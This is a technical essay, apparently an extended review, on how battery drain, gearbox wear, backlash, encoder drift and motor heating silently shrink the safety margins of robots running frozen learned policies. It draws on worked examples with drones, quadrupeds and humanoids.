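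In one test, Zhou and colleagues moved two joints of a six-axis arm back and forth at a series of constant speeds, from a cold start until the temperature settled. Both joints have harmonic drives, which are compact gears built around a flexible toothed cup. At constant speed, the motor's torque only has to balance gravity and friction. Friction reverses when the joint changes direction but gravity does not, so the two can be separated. If a joint needs 30 newton-metres on the way up and 18 on the way down through the same angle, half the difference, 6 newton-metres, is friction, and the other 24 is gravity. A walking robot almost never moves a joint at constant speed under a steady load, so its ordinary motion gives much messier data.

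Zhou and colleagues avoid months of destructive testing by using load as a substitute for wear. They attach a mass to the arm, measure the friction, and use that measurement to set a threshold. They then treat a joint as faulty if its friction exceeds the threshold without the mass attached. The rule is practical, but the test data came from loaded joints, not worn ones, so it depends on the assumption that load and wear affect friction in similar ways.

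Letting a joint cool also helps to separate wear from heat, but cooling can take hours. Bauer and colleagues tested a gearbox sized for the base joint of a heavy industrial arm, with temperature sensors in the grease, on the housing and in the surrounding air. Running the joint heated the grease from about 20 to 50 °C. Their fitted heat-transfer values imply that the grease and housing settle to a steady temperature difference within minutes, but the gearbox loses heat to the air with a time constant of about 75 minutes. At that rate, nearly half the extra warmth would remain after an hour's break, and the gearbox in the test stayed warmer than the model predicted. The researchers left the gearbox to stand for more than twelve hours before each test.

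A joint's friction at noon depends on how hard it worked that morning. A change in friction that disappears overnight is probably thermal, but one that remains at the next cold start, at the same room temperature, suggests wear or a change in the lubricant. Standard industrial arms have no temperature sensor in their gearboxes, but Bauer and colleagues estimated the grease temperature to within 1.3 K on average from the joint's motion and a sensor on the housing. That is accurate enough to remove most of the effect of heat from a friction reading.

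### Backlash and lost stiffness

Friction is only part of what wear changes. As gear teeth lose material, the free play between them grows, and the gearbox also twists more easily under load. Both effects appear in a simple model of the torque that a gearbox passes on. Let $\Delta$ be the motor angle divided by the gear ratio, minus the joint angle. With stiffness $K$ and total free play $b$:

$$\tau = \begin{cases} K(\Delta - b/2) & \text{if } \Delta > b/2 \\ 0 & \text{if } |\Delta| \le b/2 \\ K(\Delta + b/2) & \text{if } \Delta < -b/2 \end{cases}$$

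In the middle case, the gear teeth aren't touching, so the motor and the limb are disconnected. Every time the torque changes direction, as it does in each step of a walking leg, the motor has to cross this gap before it can push the other way. The limb moves freely until the teeth meet with a knock. Half a degree of backlash at a hip lets a foot 60 centimetres away move by about 5 millimetres. That rarely matters in mid-swing, but it can when the foot is on the ground and the controller is making small corrections to keep the body upright. The torque arrives late, the correction overshoots, and the joint may rattle from one side of the gap to the other.

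If the joint's stiffness $K$ falls by 20%, the gearbox twists 25% further under the same load, and the joint's natural frequency of vibration drops by about 11%. Controller gains that did not excite vibration at the old frequency may do so at the new one. Aljalbout and colleagues list vibration and instability as typical symptoms of drift in a robot's physical properties, and note that simulators rarely include backlash or material wear.

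Madsen, in *Joint Dynamics and Adaptive Feedforward Control of Lightweight Industrial Robots*, connects these changes to safety in arms that share a workspace with people. Such arms often use light strain-wave gears (harmonic drives), which flex and behave differently as they wear and as their temperature changes. An arm that infers contact from its motor torque has to subtract the predicted friction. If the real friction is 2 newton-metres higher than predicted, the difference can register as a push of 4 newtons half a metre from the joint. Friction lower than predicted can hide a real contact.

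Backlash can also speed up the wear that causes it. *Wear-Clearance-Impact Coupling in the Jansen Linkage* (2026) simulates a walking leg of bars and pins driven by a single crank. As the pins wear, clearance opens around them, and parts that used to slide against each other start to collide. While the foot is on the ground, peak contact forces are about twice those in an ideal joint. The simulated wear concentrates on a narrow arc of each hole and progresses chaotically within a single leg, so two legs built to the same drawing could loosen differently.

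Wear is also uneven between the joints of one leg. Under Archard's law, the usual estimate, the volume of material lost is proportional to contact force times sliding distance. *Durability-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization of the Jansen Linkage* (2026) applies the law to all ten pins of the same linkage and finds that the worst loses more than eight times as much material per cycle as the best. Changing the lengths of the bars cut the total loss by 56%. Both results are calculations, and the paper proposes an experiment to check the first. A leg with motors at its joints will wear in a different pattern, but probably still unevenly, because its joints also carry different loads and slide different distances.

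### Encoders, tendons and gripper pads

A joint can also move incorrectly because its sensor gives the wrong angle. An encoder measures the joint's angle from a stored zero, and a knock, a slipping magnet or a loose mounting can shift that zero. If the encoder reads $q + \delta$ when the true angle is $q$, the PD controller produces the same torque as if the target had moved by $-\delta$. A three-degree shift leaves the joint three degrees off, with no change in friction or motor strength. Any protection that relies on the measured angle shifts too, so software that keeps targets two degrees short of a mechanical stop will let the joint hit the stop if the zero has moved three degrees the wrong way.

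In many robot hands, motors in the forearm pull the fingers with tendons, which slowly lengthen under repeated load. Suppose a 300-millimetre tendon turns a finger joint through a pulley with a 10-millimetre radius. If the tendon stretches by 1%, or 3 millimetres, the finger closes 0.3 radian (about 17 degrees) less at the same motor position. If a second tendon opens the finger, the slack acts like backlash, because the motor must take it up each time the finger changes direction. Re-tensioning removes most of the error until the tendon stretches again.

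Gripper pads wear where they slide against objects. Two pads that squeeze an object from opposite sides can hold it only if each presses with at least $mg/2\mu$, where $m$ is the object's mass, $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. For a half-kilogram object, this is 3.1 newtons at a coefficient of 0.8 and 4.9 newtons at 0.5. A policy that has learned to squeeze with 4 newtons will hold the object with fresh pads but drop it once the pads become smooth or dusty, even if all the joints are working perfectly.

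How a gripper pad fails depends on its material. *Wear in multiple network elastomers arises from the continuous accumulation of molecular damage rather than microcrack growth* (2025) reports tests in which a glass lens slid back and forth over rubber-like samples under a constant load. The surface wore away as broken molecules steadily built up, not because cracks spread. If gripper pads behave the same way, their grip should change gradually. But the tests used specially made elastomers and smooth glass sliding at 2 millimetres per second, and a pad that handles cardboard and sharp metal may tear.

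### Hot motors

Heat changes the friction in a gearbox and also reduces the torque the motor can produce at high speed. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so windings that are 80 degrees hotter have nearly a third more resistance. In the example motor of the previous section, resistance rises from 0.2 ohm to about 0.26. On a 48-volt supply at 360 radians per second, 12 volts remain after the back-EMF. This drives 60 amperes through the cold windings but only 46 through the hot ones, so the available torque drops from 6 to 4.6 newton-metres. At 300 radians per second, enough voltage remains to drive 60 amperes through the hot windings, so the motor still delivers its full 6 newton-metres.

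The higher resistance also makes the motor heat up faster. At full torque, the example motor's windings give off 720 watts of heat when cold and about 945 when hot. Heat also weakens the neodymium magnets in many robot motors by roughly 0.1% per degree, so at 50 degrees above normal the motor produces about 5% less torque per ampere. A drive that calculates torque from current using a fixed constant will deliver 5.7 newton-metres when the policy's controller commands 6. These losses reverse on cooling, unless the magnets get hot enough to lose part of their magnetization permanently. Corroded connectors and damaged windings can add resistance that remains after cooling.

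Long before that point, most drives protect the motor by reducing the torque they allow, which is called thermal derating. A simple version keeps the full current limit up to one temperature, then lowers it linearly to zero at a higher one. If the example motor's limit falls from 60 amperes at 80 °C to zero at 120 °C, the limit at 100 °C is 30 amperes, and the motor can deliver at most 3 newton-metres.

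Unlike a weak battery, derating also reduces the torque available at standstill. Heat in the windings grows with the square of the torque, so a posture that doubles the load on a knee quadruples the heating. A robot that holds a deep crouch for several minutes may therefore be unable to stand up, even with a full battery and a motor that passed every earlier test. The result also depends on firmware. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that most motor drivers enforce hard limits on current and voltage that simulations leave out.

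### Wear in a robot with a learned policy

The measurements on industrial arms explain how a joint changes, but those arms did not run learned policies. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes wear in robots that did. The team trained a policy in simulation to play one-against-one soccer and ran it on the Robotis OP3, a humanoid 51 centimetres tall with twenty servo motors. The robots' performance "degraded quickly over time", mainly because hip joints came loose or joint encoders lost their calibration, so the robots needed regular maintenance.

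Both faults could plausibly cause trouble for this robot. A loose hip lets the leg tilt in directions that no encoder measures, and the robot's servos used only proportional control, which does not remove a standing error. But the observation is anecdotal, with no measurement of how loose the hips became, how many hours that took or how far performance fell. The robots were also very sensitive to battery charge, which limited them to running for five or ten minutes at a time, so a poor run late in a session could have been due to wear or low charge.

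The study's success rates do not establish whether wear affected performance. When the robot had ten seconds to get up and score, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts on hardware and 35 of 50 in simulation. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance. If the difference is real, the simulator's idealized motors could explain it just as well as worn hips. Measuring the effect of wear would require testing the same policy on the same robot before and after a known amount of use, with a full battery and a cold gearbox each time.

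Haarnoja and colleagues also modified their robot's hips to spread sideways loads more evenly, because the original parts were liable to break from fatigue, and added printed bumpers to the torso to soften falls. Fatigue cracks grow over many load cycles with little visible effect on the motion, until the part suddenly fails. Bittencourt's earlier thesis notes that gear wear may take several years to become significant but can then develop rapidly. Until a part breaks, the friction and backlash formulas still describe the joint, though their parameters change. When a gear tooth shears off or a tendon snaps, the motor is no longer connected to the limb, and adjusting the parameters can't make the formulas fit.

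## Why a policy often cannot see the change

A policy can compensate for a weak battery or a worn gearbox only if its inputs differ from those of a healthy robot, and often they don't. Most wear goes unmeasured because ordinary robots have no sensors for friction, backlash or the grip of a worn pad. Robots usually do measure battery voltage, but engineers often leave the reading out of the policy's inputs. Other changes don't show up in any single reading, so a policy could infer them only by comparing past commands with the motion that followed.

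Even careful researchers often leave available readings out of a policy's inputs. Bjelonic and colleagues logged the charge of their quadrupeds' batteries on a running track to calculate energy use, but their policy's 48 inputs included no voltage, current or temperature. During training, they gave the critic, the network that estimates future reward, another 305 numbers that covered ground friction and terrain shape but not the state of the battery or motors. The monkey-bar humanoid's teacher policies received the simulated battery voltage, but the deployed policy did not.

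A robot's log may also include torque values even though the robot has no torque sensor. Jubien, Gautier and Janot point out that for most robots the only available data are the motor position and a calculated torque, which is the requested current multiplied by a fixed gain. If the drive cannot supply that current, or the magnets have weakened, the logged torque is higher than the torque the joint produced.

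### A decision process with a hidden parameter

Together with the states, actions and rewards, the dynamics rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ makes up a Markov decision process, the usual model of a task in reinforcement learning. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, added a parameter that affects the dynamics but that the agent cannot observe. With $\phi$ for this hidden parameter, the rule becomes

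$$T(s' \mid s, a, \phi), \qquad \phi \sim P_\Phi$$

where $P_\Phi$ gives the probability of each value before the task starts. For a robot, $\phi$ might contain the available voltage and the friction of every joint. If the agent knew $\phi$, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process. Without that knowledge, it can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible value, and update it from experience:

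$$b_t(\phi) \propto P_\Phi(\phi) \prod_{i<t} T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \phi)$$

Each factor in the product is the probability of one observed transition if $\phi$ were the true value. Values of $\phi$ that make the robot's observed motion more likely therefore gain weight, while the others lose it.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris assume that $\phi$ stays fixed during a task and that the agent knows when it changes. Both assumptions suit their example of a player who picks up a new bat. Joint wear roughly satisfies the first over a single walk but violates the second, because the policy receives no signal that a gearbox has loosened since last month. Voltage sag breaks both within a fraction of a second. Later work relaxes these assumptions. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes an extension in which the parameter drifts from one episode to the next, as wear does. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners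 via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which concerns teamwork with unfamiliar partners, lets the parameter change within an episode depending on states and actions. This suits a battery, because the policy's actions drain it. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, add a cost function for unsafe outcomes.

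A hidden parameter matters only if it changes the best action. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested this difference in two simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The best policy is the same for every pole they tried, because the cart should always move in the direction the pole is falling. In acrobot, a motor between two hinged links has to swing them upright, and a policy learned with one pair of link masses generally does badly with another. A learner that updated its estimate of the hidden parameters came close to the best possible performance within five attempts, while one that started from an average model took fifteen. A low battery probably changes the best action more when a robot jumps than when it walks slowly.

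### Identical inputs, different correct actions

Suppose one of Spot's joints is at rest in its default position and needs 6 newton-metres to push off. With the published gains, a policy output of 0.5 commands that torque. If the actuator delivers only 80% of the commanded torque, the joint gets 4.8 newton-metres, and the policy would have to output 0.625 to get 6. The angle, speed and body posture are the same whether or not the actuator is weakened, so a policy that uses only present readings has to give the same output in both cases.

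A policy trained on both kinds of actuator learns a compromise. If the two are equally common and the penalty grows with the square of the torque error, the best single output is about 0.55. That output produces 6.6 newton-metres on the strong actuator and 5.3 on the weak one, so neither delivers the required torque.

A short history of commands and joint speeds can distinguish the strong actuator from the weak one. With an inertia of 0.5 kg·m² and no other load, a constant command of 6 newton-metres raises the joint speed by 0.24 radians per second in one 50 Hz cycle with the strong actuator and by 0.19 with the weak one. Sensor noise may hide this difference in one cycle, but averaging fifty such comparisons reduces independent noise about sevenfold. Spot's inputs include the policy's previous output but not the previous joint speed, so the policy cannot calculate how much the speed changed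 in response.

Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) note in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* that the true physical configuration is easy to read in a simulator but hard to obtain on a real robot. They instead give their policy an estimate that a network computes from recent states and actions. The amount of information in that history limits how well any such estimate can work.

### A joint without a torque sensor

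Consider one joint whose motor turns a command $u$ into a torque $gu$, where the gain $g$ is 1 when the motor is healthy. With inertia $J$, friction $F$ and a load $L$ such as gravity:

$$J\ddot q = gu - F - L$$

The robot records the command and the joint's motion but has no torque sensor. If the motor loses 20% of its gain, dividing both sides of the equation by 0.8 gives an equivalent one:

$$J\ddot q = 0.8\,gu - F - L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1.25J\,\ddot q = gu - 1.25F - 1.25L$$

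The right-hand equation describes a joint with a healthy motor and 25% more inertia, friction and load. The two joints respond identically to every command. For a joint with $J = 0.5$ kg·m², $F = 2$ and $L = 8$ newton-metres, the accelerations in radians per second squared are:

| Command (N·m) | Healthy joint | 20% less gain | 25% more inertia, friction and load | 25% more load only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
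| 15 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| 25 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 26 |

A history of varied commands rules out some explanations. Extra load alone lowers every acceleration by the same 4 units, whereas a loss of gain also reduces how much each additional newton-metre raises the acceleration. Xiao and colleagues model these effects separately, with one term for motion that occurs whatever the command and another that multiplies the command. In their view, wind changes only the first term, but dragging a box behind a car can change both. No history of free motion can distinguish the two middle columns of the table, because free motion determines only the ratios $g/J$, $F/J$ and $L/J$.

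This ambiguity is harmless in free motion, because the joint moves the same way and needs the same commands under either explanation. It matters when the joint pushes on something. With a command of 20 newton-metres against a fixed object, the weak motor exerts 6 newton-metres and the heavily loaded joint exerts 7.5, so a policy that identifies the wrong cause will get its contact force wrong. The ambiguity also matters for maintenance, because a new gearbox will not restore a motor's lost gain.

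A torque sensor between the gearbox and the limb, or a test with a known weight, would distinguish a weak motor from a heavily loaded joint. When the joint lifts slowly at a steady speed, both cases require a command of 12.5 newton-metres. Adding a weight that exerts 2 newton-metres raises the required command by 2.5 newton-metres with the weak motor but by only 2 with the heavily loaded joint. A current sensor would only partly distinguish the two cases. It shows whether the drive supplied the requested current, but weakened magnets reduce torque even when the current is normal.

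In *Global Identification of Drive Gains Parameters of Robots Using a Known Payload*, Gautier and Briot (2012) applied the known-weight method to a six-joint industrial arm. The arm followed one trajectory unloaded and another with a 4.59 kg payload, whose known mass set the scale of all the estimates. The estimated gains differed from the manufacturer's figures by about 11% on average and by up to 21%. Yet correcting the gains reduced the fitted model's relative error only from 4.3% to 4.0%. With the manufacturer's gains, the other parameters had apparently compensated for most of the gain error, much as they do in the table.

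Bjelonic and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their quadrupeds. They showed that scaling inertia, damping and both controller gains by a common factor leaves a joint's motion unchanged, so they treat the gains as known and fit only the rest. If the drive delivers less torque than those gains imply, the fit will tend to overestimate inertia and friction. In a related case from their bench tests, every fit made with the motor firmware's built-in compensation switched on included about 0.008 kg·m² of inertia that did not physically exist, roughly half the drive's real inertia. They could tell this was an artefact because they knew the masses attached to the motor and could switch the compensation off.

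### Motion that contains the information

Even parameters that experiments can separate may stay mixed up if the robot does not move in the right way. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, illustrate this with a simple mass and damper. In each step a command $u_t$ moves the mass with strength $c$, and damping $d$ resists its speed $\dot x_t$. If the damping estimate $\hat d$ is wrong, the average error in the estimate $\hat c$ is

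$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c] - c = (\hat d - d)\,\frac{\sum_t u_t \dot x_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}$$

Under a steady push, command and speed are large at the same time, so much of the damping error passes into $\hat c$. Pushing twice as hard doubles both $u_t$ and $\dot x_t$ and leaves the fraction unchanged. Alternating between strong and weak commands helps because it keeps the sum in the numerator small. In the simulated test of Shin and colleagues, a search based on the steady push reproduced the recorded motion with an error close to the noise level, but the parameters it found were badly wrong and failed to predict a new motion.

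Shin and colleagues then designed command sequences to distinguish many parameters at once and tested them on a simulated Go2 with 50 unknown values. The average error for joint friction was 11% of the search range, compared with 21% when the robot just walked in each direction. Policies fell in 22% of trials without any identification, 2.6% when retrained with estimates from plain walking, and 0.7% when retrained with estimates from the designed motion. Ordinary walking therefore supplied most of the useful information in this test. On a real humanoid, the designed motion reduced prediction error by 14.4%, and ordinary commands reduced it by 11.9%. They report only limited improvement in the humanoid's control, possibly because its onboard sensors restricted what they could identify.

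Engineers use the term excitation for motion that reveals a parameter's effect. A standing robot provides none for battery voltage, because a lower voltage reduces the available torque only at high speed. The example motor from the battery section can deliver the same torque on 36 volts as on 48 at speeds up to 240 radians per second. If the drive controls current, $T(s' \mid s, a, \phi)$ has the same value for both voltages in every transition below that speed. The factors in the belief formula then cancel, so the belief about voltage is the same after an hour of standing or slow walking as it was at the start. No estimator can improve on this from motion alone, even with a larger network or longer memory, so the first motion that provides information about the voltage may be a jump that fails.

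Actuators have other faults that gentle motion doesn't reveal. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) notes that real motors deliver less than the commanded torque when the torque is high. But very hard commands can hide information too. In *Around the World* (2026), which describes a 270-gram quadruped, the joint's stiffness and its motor's inertia became hard to tell apart once the commanded effort reached its limit. A stiffer controller cannot add torque beyond the limit, so its stiffness no longer affects the motion. The researchers kept the stiffness estimate close to the firmware's setting to reduce the ambiguity.

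Safe test motions also cover a limited range of frequencies. Bjelonic and colleagues recommend sweeping the joints up to half the policy's rate, or 25 Hz for a policy that runs at 50 Hz. Structural limits kept them to 2 Hz on ANYmal and 8 to 10 Hz on their other robots. Those sweeps were enough to identify the dynamics of walking, but they could miss a fault that appears only in faster motion.

### How feedback hides slow degradation

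Feedback control keeps motion close to its target despite disturbances, and it compensates for slow degradation in the same way. Suppose a joint needs 12 newton-metres for a repeated movement, its command cannot exceed 20, and the control loops correct the error fully. If gain is the fraction of the commanded torque that the joint receives, the command is 12 at a gain of 1, 15 at 0.8, and 20 at 0.6. The movement looks the same at all three gains, but the reserve between the command and its limit shrinks from 8 newton-metres to zero. The movement visibly fails only when the gain falls further. At 0.5, for example, the joint gets 10 of the 12 newton-metres it needs.

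Real control loops correct less perfectly, and each hides a different part of the change. Current control hides a draining battery until the duty cycle reaches 100%. With a PD controller, the change partly shows in the joint angle. For a stiffness of 60 newton-metres per radian and a load of 6 newton-metres, the standing error grows from 0.1 to 0.125 radian when the gain falls by 20%. The policy may then move its target to compensate. Some firmware also estimates friction and adds torque to cancel it, so much of the early effect of wear never reaches the policy's inputs. Aljalbout and colleagues note that manufacturers often restrict access to this firmware, so the people who train the policy may not know what it corrects.

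Commands, motor currents and duty cycles rise to keep the motion the same, so they change before the motion does. A monitor that looks only for unusual motion will therefore detect the problem late. A policy that receives its own previous output as input has a little of this evidence, but that output doesn't include corrections made inside the drive.

Feedback also makes the recorded data harder, though not impossible, to interpret. Under PD control, the command, angle and speed vary together, so a given change in speed tends to come with the same change in command. Repetitive walking can then resemble the steady push in the mass-and-damper example. Even so, *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) presents a method that fits actuator models using only commanded positions and measured joint angles and velocities, with no torque, current or voltage data.

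### Voltage, current and temperature as inputs

Much of this difficulty looks avoidable. Voltage, current and temperature sensors are cheap, and many robots already have them because drives need current measurements to control torque and protection circuits monitor voltage. Adding a few numbers to a policy with 48 inputs takes very little computation. The case for including battery voltage is strong. The motor equation relates voltage to torque at every speed, so a reading of 36 volts taken while the robot is standing is enough to predict that the example motor will have only 3 newton-metres at 300 radians per second. Leaving voltage out therefore seems a poor design choice for robots that jump or run.

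A resting voltage still doesn't show how far the voltage will sag under load. The earlier 44-volt pack could supply a 2-kilowatt burst with a resistance of 0.15 ohm but not with 0.25, yet its voltage is almost the same in both cases while the robot stands still. A policy with some memory can detect the difference by comparing current and voltage before and after the load changes. If the current rises from 5 to 25 amperes and the voltage drops by 3 volts, the resistance is about 0.15 ohm, while a 5-volt drop implies 0.25.

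The same sensors are much less useful for wear:

| Change | What the readings show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Drained battery | Lower voltage, even at rest | Sag in the next burst, until the load varies |
| Hot motor | Higher temperature, if the sensor is close to the windings | The firmware's rule for reducing torque |
| Gearbox friction | More current for the same motion | Whether wear, cold grease or extra load is the cause |
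| Backlash | Brief current changes when torque reverses, at most | The size of the gap |
| Shifted encoder zero | Almost nothing | The true joint angle |
| Smooth gripper pad | Nothing until the object slips | The remaining grip |

A policy can also learn to use a reading only if the reading varies in training, and an input that never varied can be worse than no input. Suppose one of the policy's outputs contains the term $wV + b$, where $V$ is the battery voltage, and the simulator always supplies 48 volts. Training can fix only the sum $48w + b$, so the choices $w = 0, b = 0$ and $w = 0.1, b = -4.8$ give identical behaviour in every simulated episode. On a real robot at 40 volts, the first choice adds nothing to the output and the second adds −0.8. With Spot's scaling, −0.8 moves the joint's target by 0.16 radian, or about nine degrees, for no physical reason.

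When the simulator varies the voltage reading, it also has to reduce the available motor torque as the voltage falls, which requires a model of the battery and motor. If the simulated motors keep their full strength, the policy gains nothing by responding to the reading and may learn to ignore it. The simulator also has to vary the battery's resistance separately from its charge. Otherwise the policy learns how far a fresh pack's voltage sags from each resting voltage and will apply the same relationship to an old one.

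## How safe behaviour comes to fail

A frozen policy that cannot detect a weak battery or a worn joint keeps sending the commands that suited the healthy robot. Often this does no harm, because most motions use only part of what the hardware can do. The robot becomes unsafe when a motion needs more than the hardware can still deliver, and where that happens depends on both the policy and the hardware.

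To make this precise, consider the states from which a robot can still stay within its limits. With $\phi$ for the hidden parameters, as before, the recoverable set of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi, \phi) = \{\, s_0 : c_i(s_t, a_t) \le 0 \ \text{for every } i \text{ and every } t \ge 0 \,\}$$

where the robot starts in $s_0$ and follows $\pi$ under the dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a, \phi)$. Random disturbances would turn membership into a probability, but the idea is the same. A lower voltage or a looser gearbox usually shrinks the set, even though $\pi$ stays the same. A state that the robot passes through on every run can then end up outside it. Engineers who test a policy on a fresh robot are measuring the recoverable set of the fresh robot only.

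### From a weak response to a fall

When a running quadruped swings a leg forward, the motor may deliver less torque than the policy was trained with. The leg then moves more slowly, so the joint lags further behind its target and the PD controller commands more torque. If the motor can supply that extra torque, the leg arrives a little late and the robot keeps running.

If the command exceeds the torque-speed limit, the motor saturates, and a larger command no longer produces more torque. Feedback then can't correct a growing error at that joint. The foot lands late or short, and the body pitches further forward than in a normal stride. The policy may well respond with a longer, faster step. But the motor must then turn faster, and at low voltage it has the least torque available at high speed. The extra current also makes the voltage sag further.

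Saturation can also have effects after it ends. In a controller with an integral term, the sum of past errors keeps growing while a motor is saturated, and it later pushes the robot past its target until the sum shrinks again. The Crazyflie's firmware, which Sánchez Roncero and colleagues reproduced in their simulator, caps this sum but does not correct it when the motors saturate.

By this stage the robot may be in states it never encountered in training, because simulated episodes tend to end as soon as the robot gets into serious difficulty. When Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained drones to follow a circle, an episode ended once the drone was more than 1.25 metres from its reference point. They also started some episodes from disturbed positions so that the policy could practise recovering. Outside the states covered in training, the network still computes a command, which may happen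 to be a good one, but no reward in training depended on what it did there.

### A drone with one metre to stop

A drone descending towards the floor shows how quickly a margin can disappear. Let its speed be $v$ and its maximum thrust $r$ times its weight. Gravity cancels one unit of $r$, so the drone can slow down at $(r-1)g$, and its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2(r-1)g}$$

Suppose the drone descends at 3 metres per second and has 1 metre in which to stop. With a full four-cell battery at 16.8 volts and a maximum thrust of twice its weight, it stops in 0.46 metres. If thrust varies with the square of voltage, a drop to 14 volts reduces the thrust-to-weight ratio $r$ from 2 to 1.39, and the drone needs 1.18 metres to stop.

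| Battery voltage (V) | Maximum thrust ÷ weight | Stopping distance from 3 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 | 2.00 | 0.46 |
| 15.4 | 1.68 | 0.67 |
| 14.0 | 1.39 | 1.18 |
| 12.6 | 1.13 | 3.67 |

At 14 volts, the drone reaches the floor at about 1.2 metres per second. The voltage has fallen by 17% and the maximum thrust by 31%, but the spare thrust, which does all the braking, has fallen by 61%. The policy would have needed only a small correction, because the same drone on the same battery would have stopped about 4 centimetres above the floor if it had braked from 2.7 metres per second.

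Hovering would have given little warning. *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* tracks the remaining reserve through the fraction of the currently available rotor speed that the controller requests. Thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, so for this drone the fraction in a hover rises from 71% at 16.8 volts to 85% at 14 volts, and the drone still hovers perfectly well at 85%.

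The example leaves out several effects that matter at this scale. It assumes that the rotors reach full thrust at once, that the voltage stays constant while they do so, and that none of the thrust goes into keeping the drone level. Each assumption makes the calculated stopping distance too short. With the 50-millisecond motor lag that Sánchez Roncero and colleagues measured on the Crazyflie, the drone would travel roughly 15 centimetres further. The example also ignores air drag, which would help the drone stop.

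The result also depends on the assumption that thrust grows with the square of voltage. On the Crazyflie, thrust grows roughly as voltage to the power 1.6. With that exponent, $r$ falls only to 1.49 at 14 volts and the drone stops in 0.93 metres, just inside the limit, although motor lag would push the distance past the limit again. The voltage at which the drone hits the floor is therefore uncertain, but in every version a 17% loss of voltage makes the stopping distance about double or more.

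### Rewards for speed use up the reserve

Training largely determines whether a robot has a reserve to lose. In the drone-racing experiments of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, the reward function favoured progress towards the next gate, gave a bonus for passing through it, and penalised rapid rotation and straying from the course. It gave no reward for unused thrust, so training did not encourage the policy to keep any in reserve.

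One comparison used two sets of policies, one trained under the firmware's standard limit on thrust commands and the other under a limit 25% higher. Neither set received voltage as an input. The higher limit cut the average time for twenty laps from 106.2 to 99.8 seconds and raised the average peak speed from 6.1 to 6.7 metres per second, so the policies used at least part of the extra thrust to fly faster. In the hardest circle test, at 4.08 metres per second, the policy with the higher limit tracked worse on the real drone than the one with the standard limit, and it saturated the motors more than the simulation had predicted.

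The drones completed every lap without crashing in all 27 of the study's races, including nine with a policy that also measured voltage. They flew near their limits, but the firmware compensated for falling voltage and the simulator had included the battery during training.

### The treadmill experiments of 2023

In *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2023) trained policies for the KAIST Hound, a 45-kilogram electric quadruped. For one policy, the simulator clipped every torque command to what the motor could produce at its current speed, using the motor equation from the battery section and a cap on peak torque. They trained another policy without these limits. Both policies ran at 6.5 metres per second in simulation.

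They then tested the policies on a treadmill in speed steps of half a metre per second, and counted a speed as a success if the robot held it for ten seconds. The policy trained with the motor limits reached 6.5 metres per second, which was the fastest run by an electric legged robot at the time, according to the study. With the policy trained without those limits, the robot reached 4.5 metres per second and fell at 5.

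Shin and colleagues helped identify the cause by running the unconstrained policy in a simulator with the motor limits switched on. Its reward did not change below 3 metres per second, because it commanded no torques beyond the motors' limits at those speeds. The reward began to drop at about 4 metres per second and dropped further as speed increased. Only the motor limits had changed, so only they could explain the loss in simulation. On the real robot, the two policies began to diverge at a similar speed. Above 3.5 metres per second, the difference between simulated and real reward stopped growing for the constrained policy but kept growing for the unconstrained one until the robot fell.

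The treadmill results give each controller's best speed but not how often it fell. Still, the difference of 2 metres per second spans four of the test's speed increments and is hard to attribute to chance. Leaving out the motor limits also reduced speed more than the other two changes tested. A policy trained without a reward for an even gait reached 6.0 metres per second, apparently because one motor saturated before the others, and a robot with heavier feet reached 5.5.

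Over four training runs with different random seeds, policies trained with clipping also learned to issue far fewer commands beyond the limit, because these commands produced no extra torque in the constrained simulator while the reward still penalized the abrupt change in the command.

These experiments show the effect of limits missing from a simulator, but they provide no evidence about battery ageing. The researchers had charged the motor battery to 81 volts, close to its maximum of 84. The link to a draining battery is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The pack has twenty cells in series, so its voltage would fall towards 60 volts as it emptied, lowering the motors' top speed. At some point, the constrained policy would also command more torque than the motors could supply. The study did not measure how much speed the robot would lose before it fell.

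### Sudden and gradual failure

As their batteries drain, some robots slow down and others fall over. The difference depends largely on whether a small error grows once the motor is saturated. An arm that lacks the torque to lift a box quickly will lift it slowly, or stop partway with the error constant. A balancing robot that lacks the torque to right itself will keep falling, because its weight pulls it over harder the further it leans.

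Consider a 40-kilogram humanoid that balances using only its ankles, with its centre of mass 0.8 metres above them. Holding a small lean of $\theta$ radians takes a torque of about $mgl\,\theta$, so the largest lean from which it can recover, starting at rest, is

$$\theta_{\max} = \frac{\tau_{\max}}{mgl}$$

With 60 newton-metres of ankle torque, the robot can recover from a lean of up to about 11 degrees without stepping. If the motors overheat and the drives cut the torque to 45 newton-metres, that limit falls to about 8 degrees. A push that leaves the robot leaning by 9 degrees, from which it would recover when cool, then requires about 4 newton-metres more than the hot motors can supply. The lean grows to about 21 degrees within a second, and the robot will fall unless it takes a step.

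Flight falls between these cases. A drone that cannot follow a tight turn may just fly a wider one, which is harmless if there is room. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing drone that lost far more thrust than the drone in the descent example. During one flight on an excessively drained battery, its maximum rotor speed fell from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, below the lowest value used in training. This cut its maximum thrust by more than half. The drone still completed all five laps, including a vertical loop in each, although more slowly than usual.

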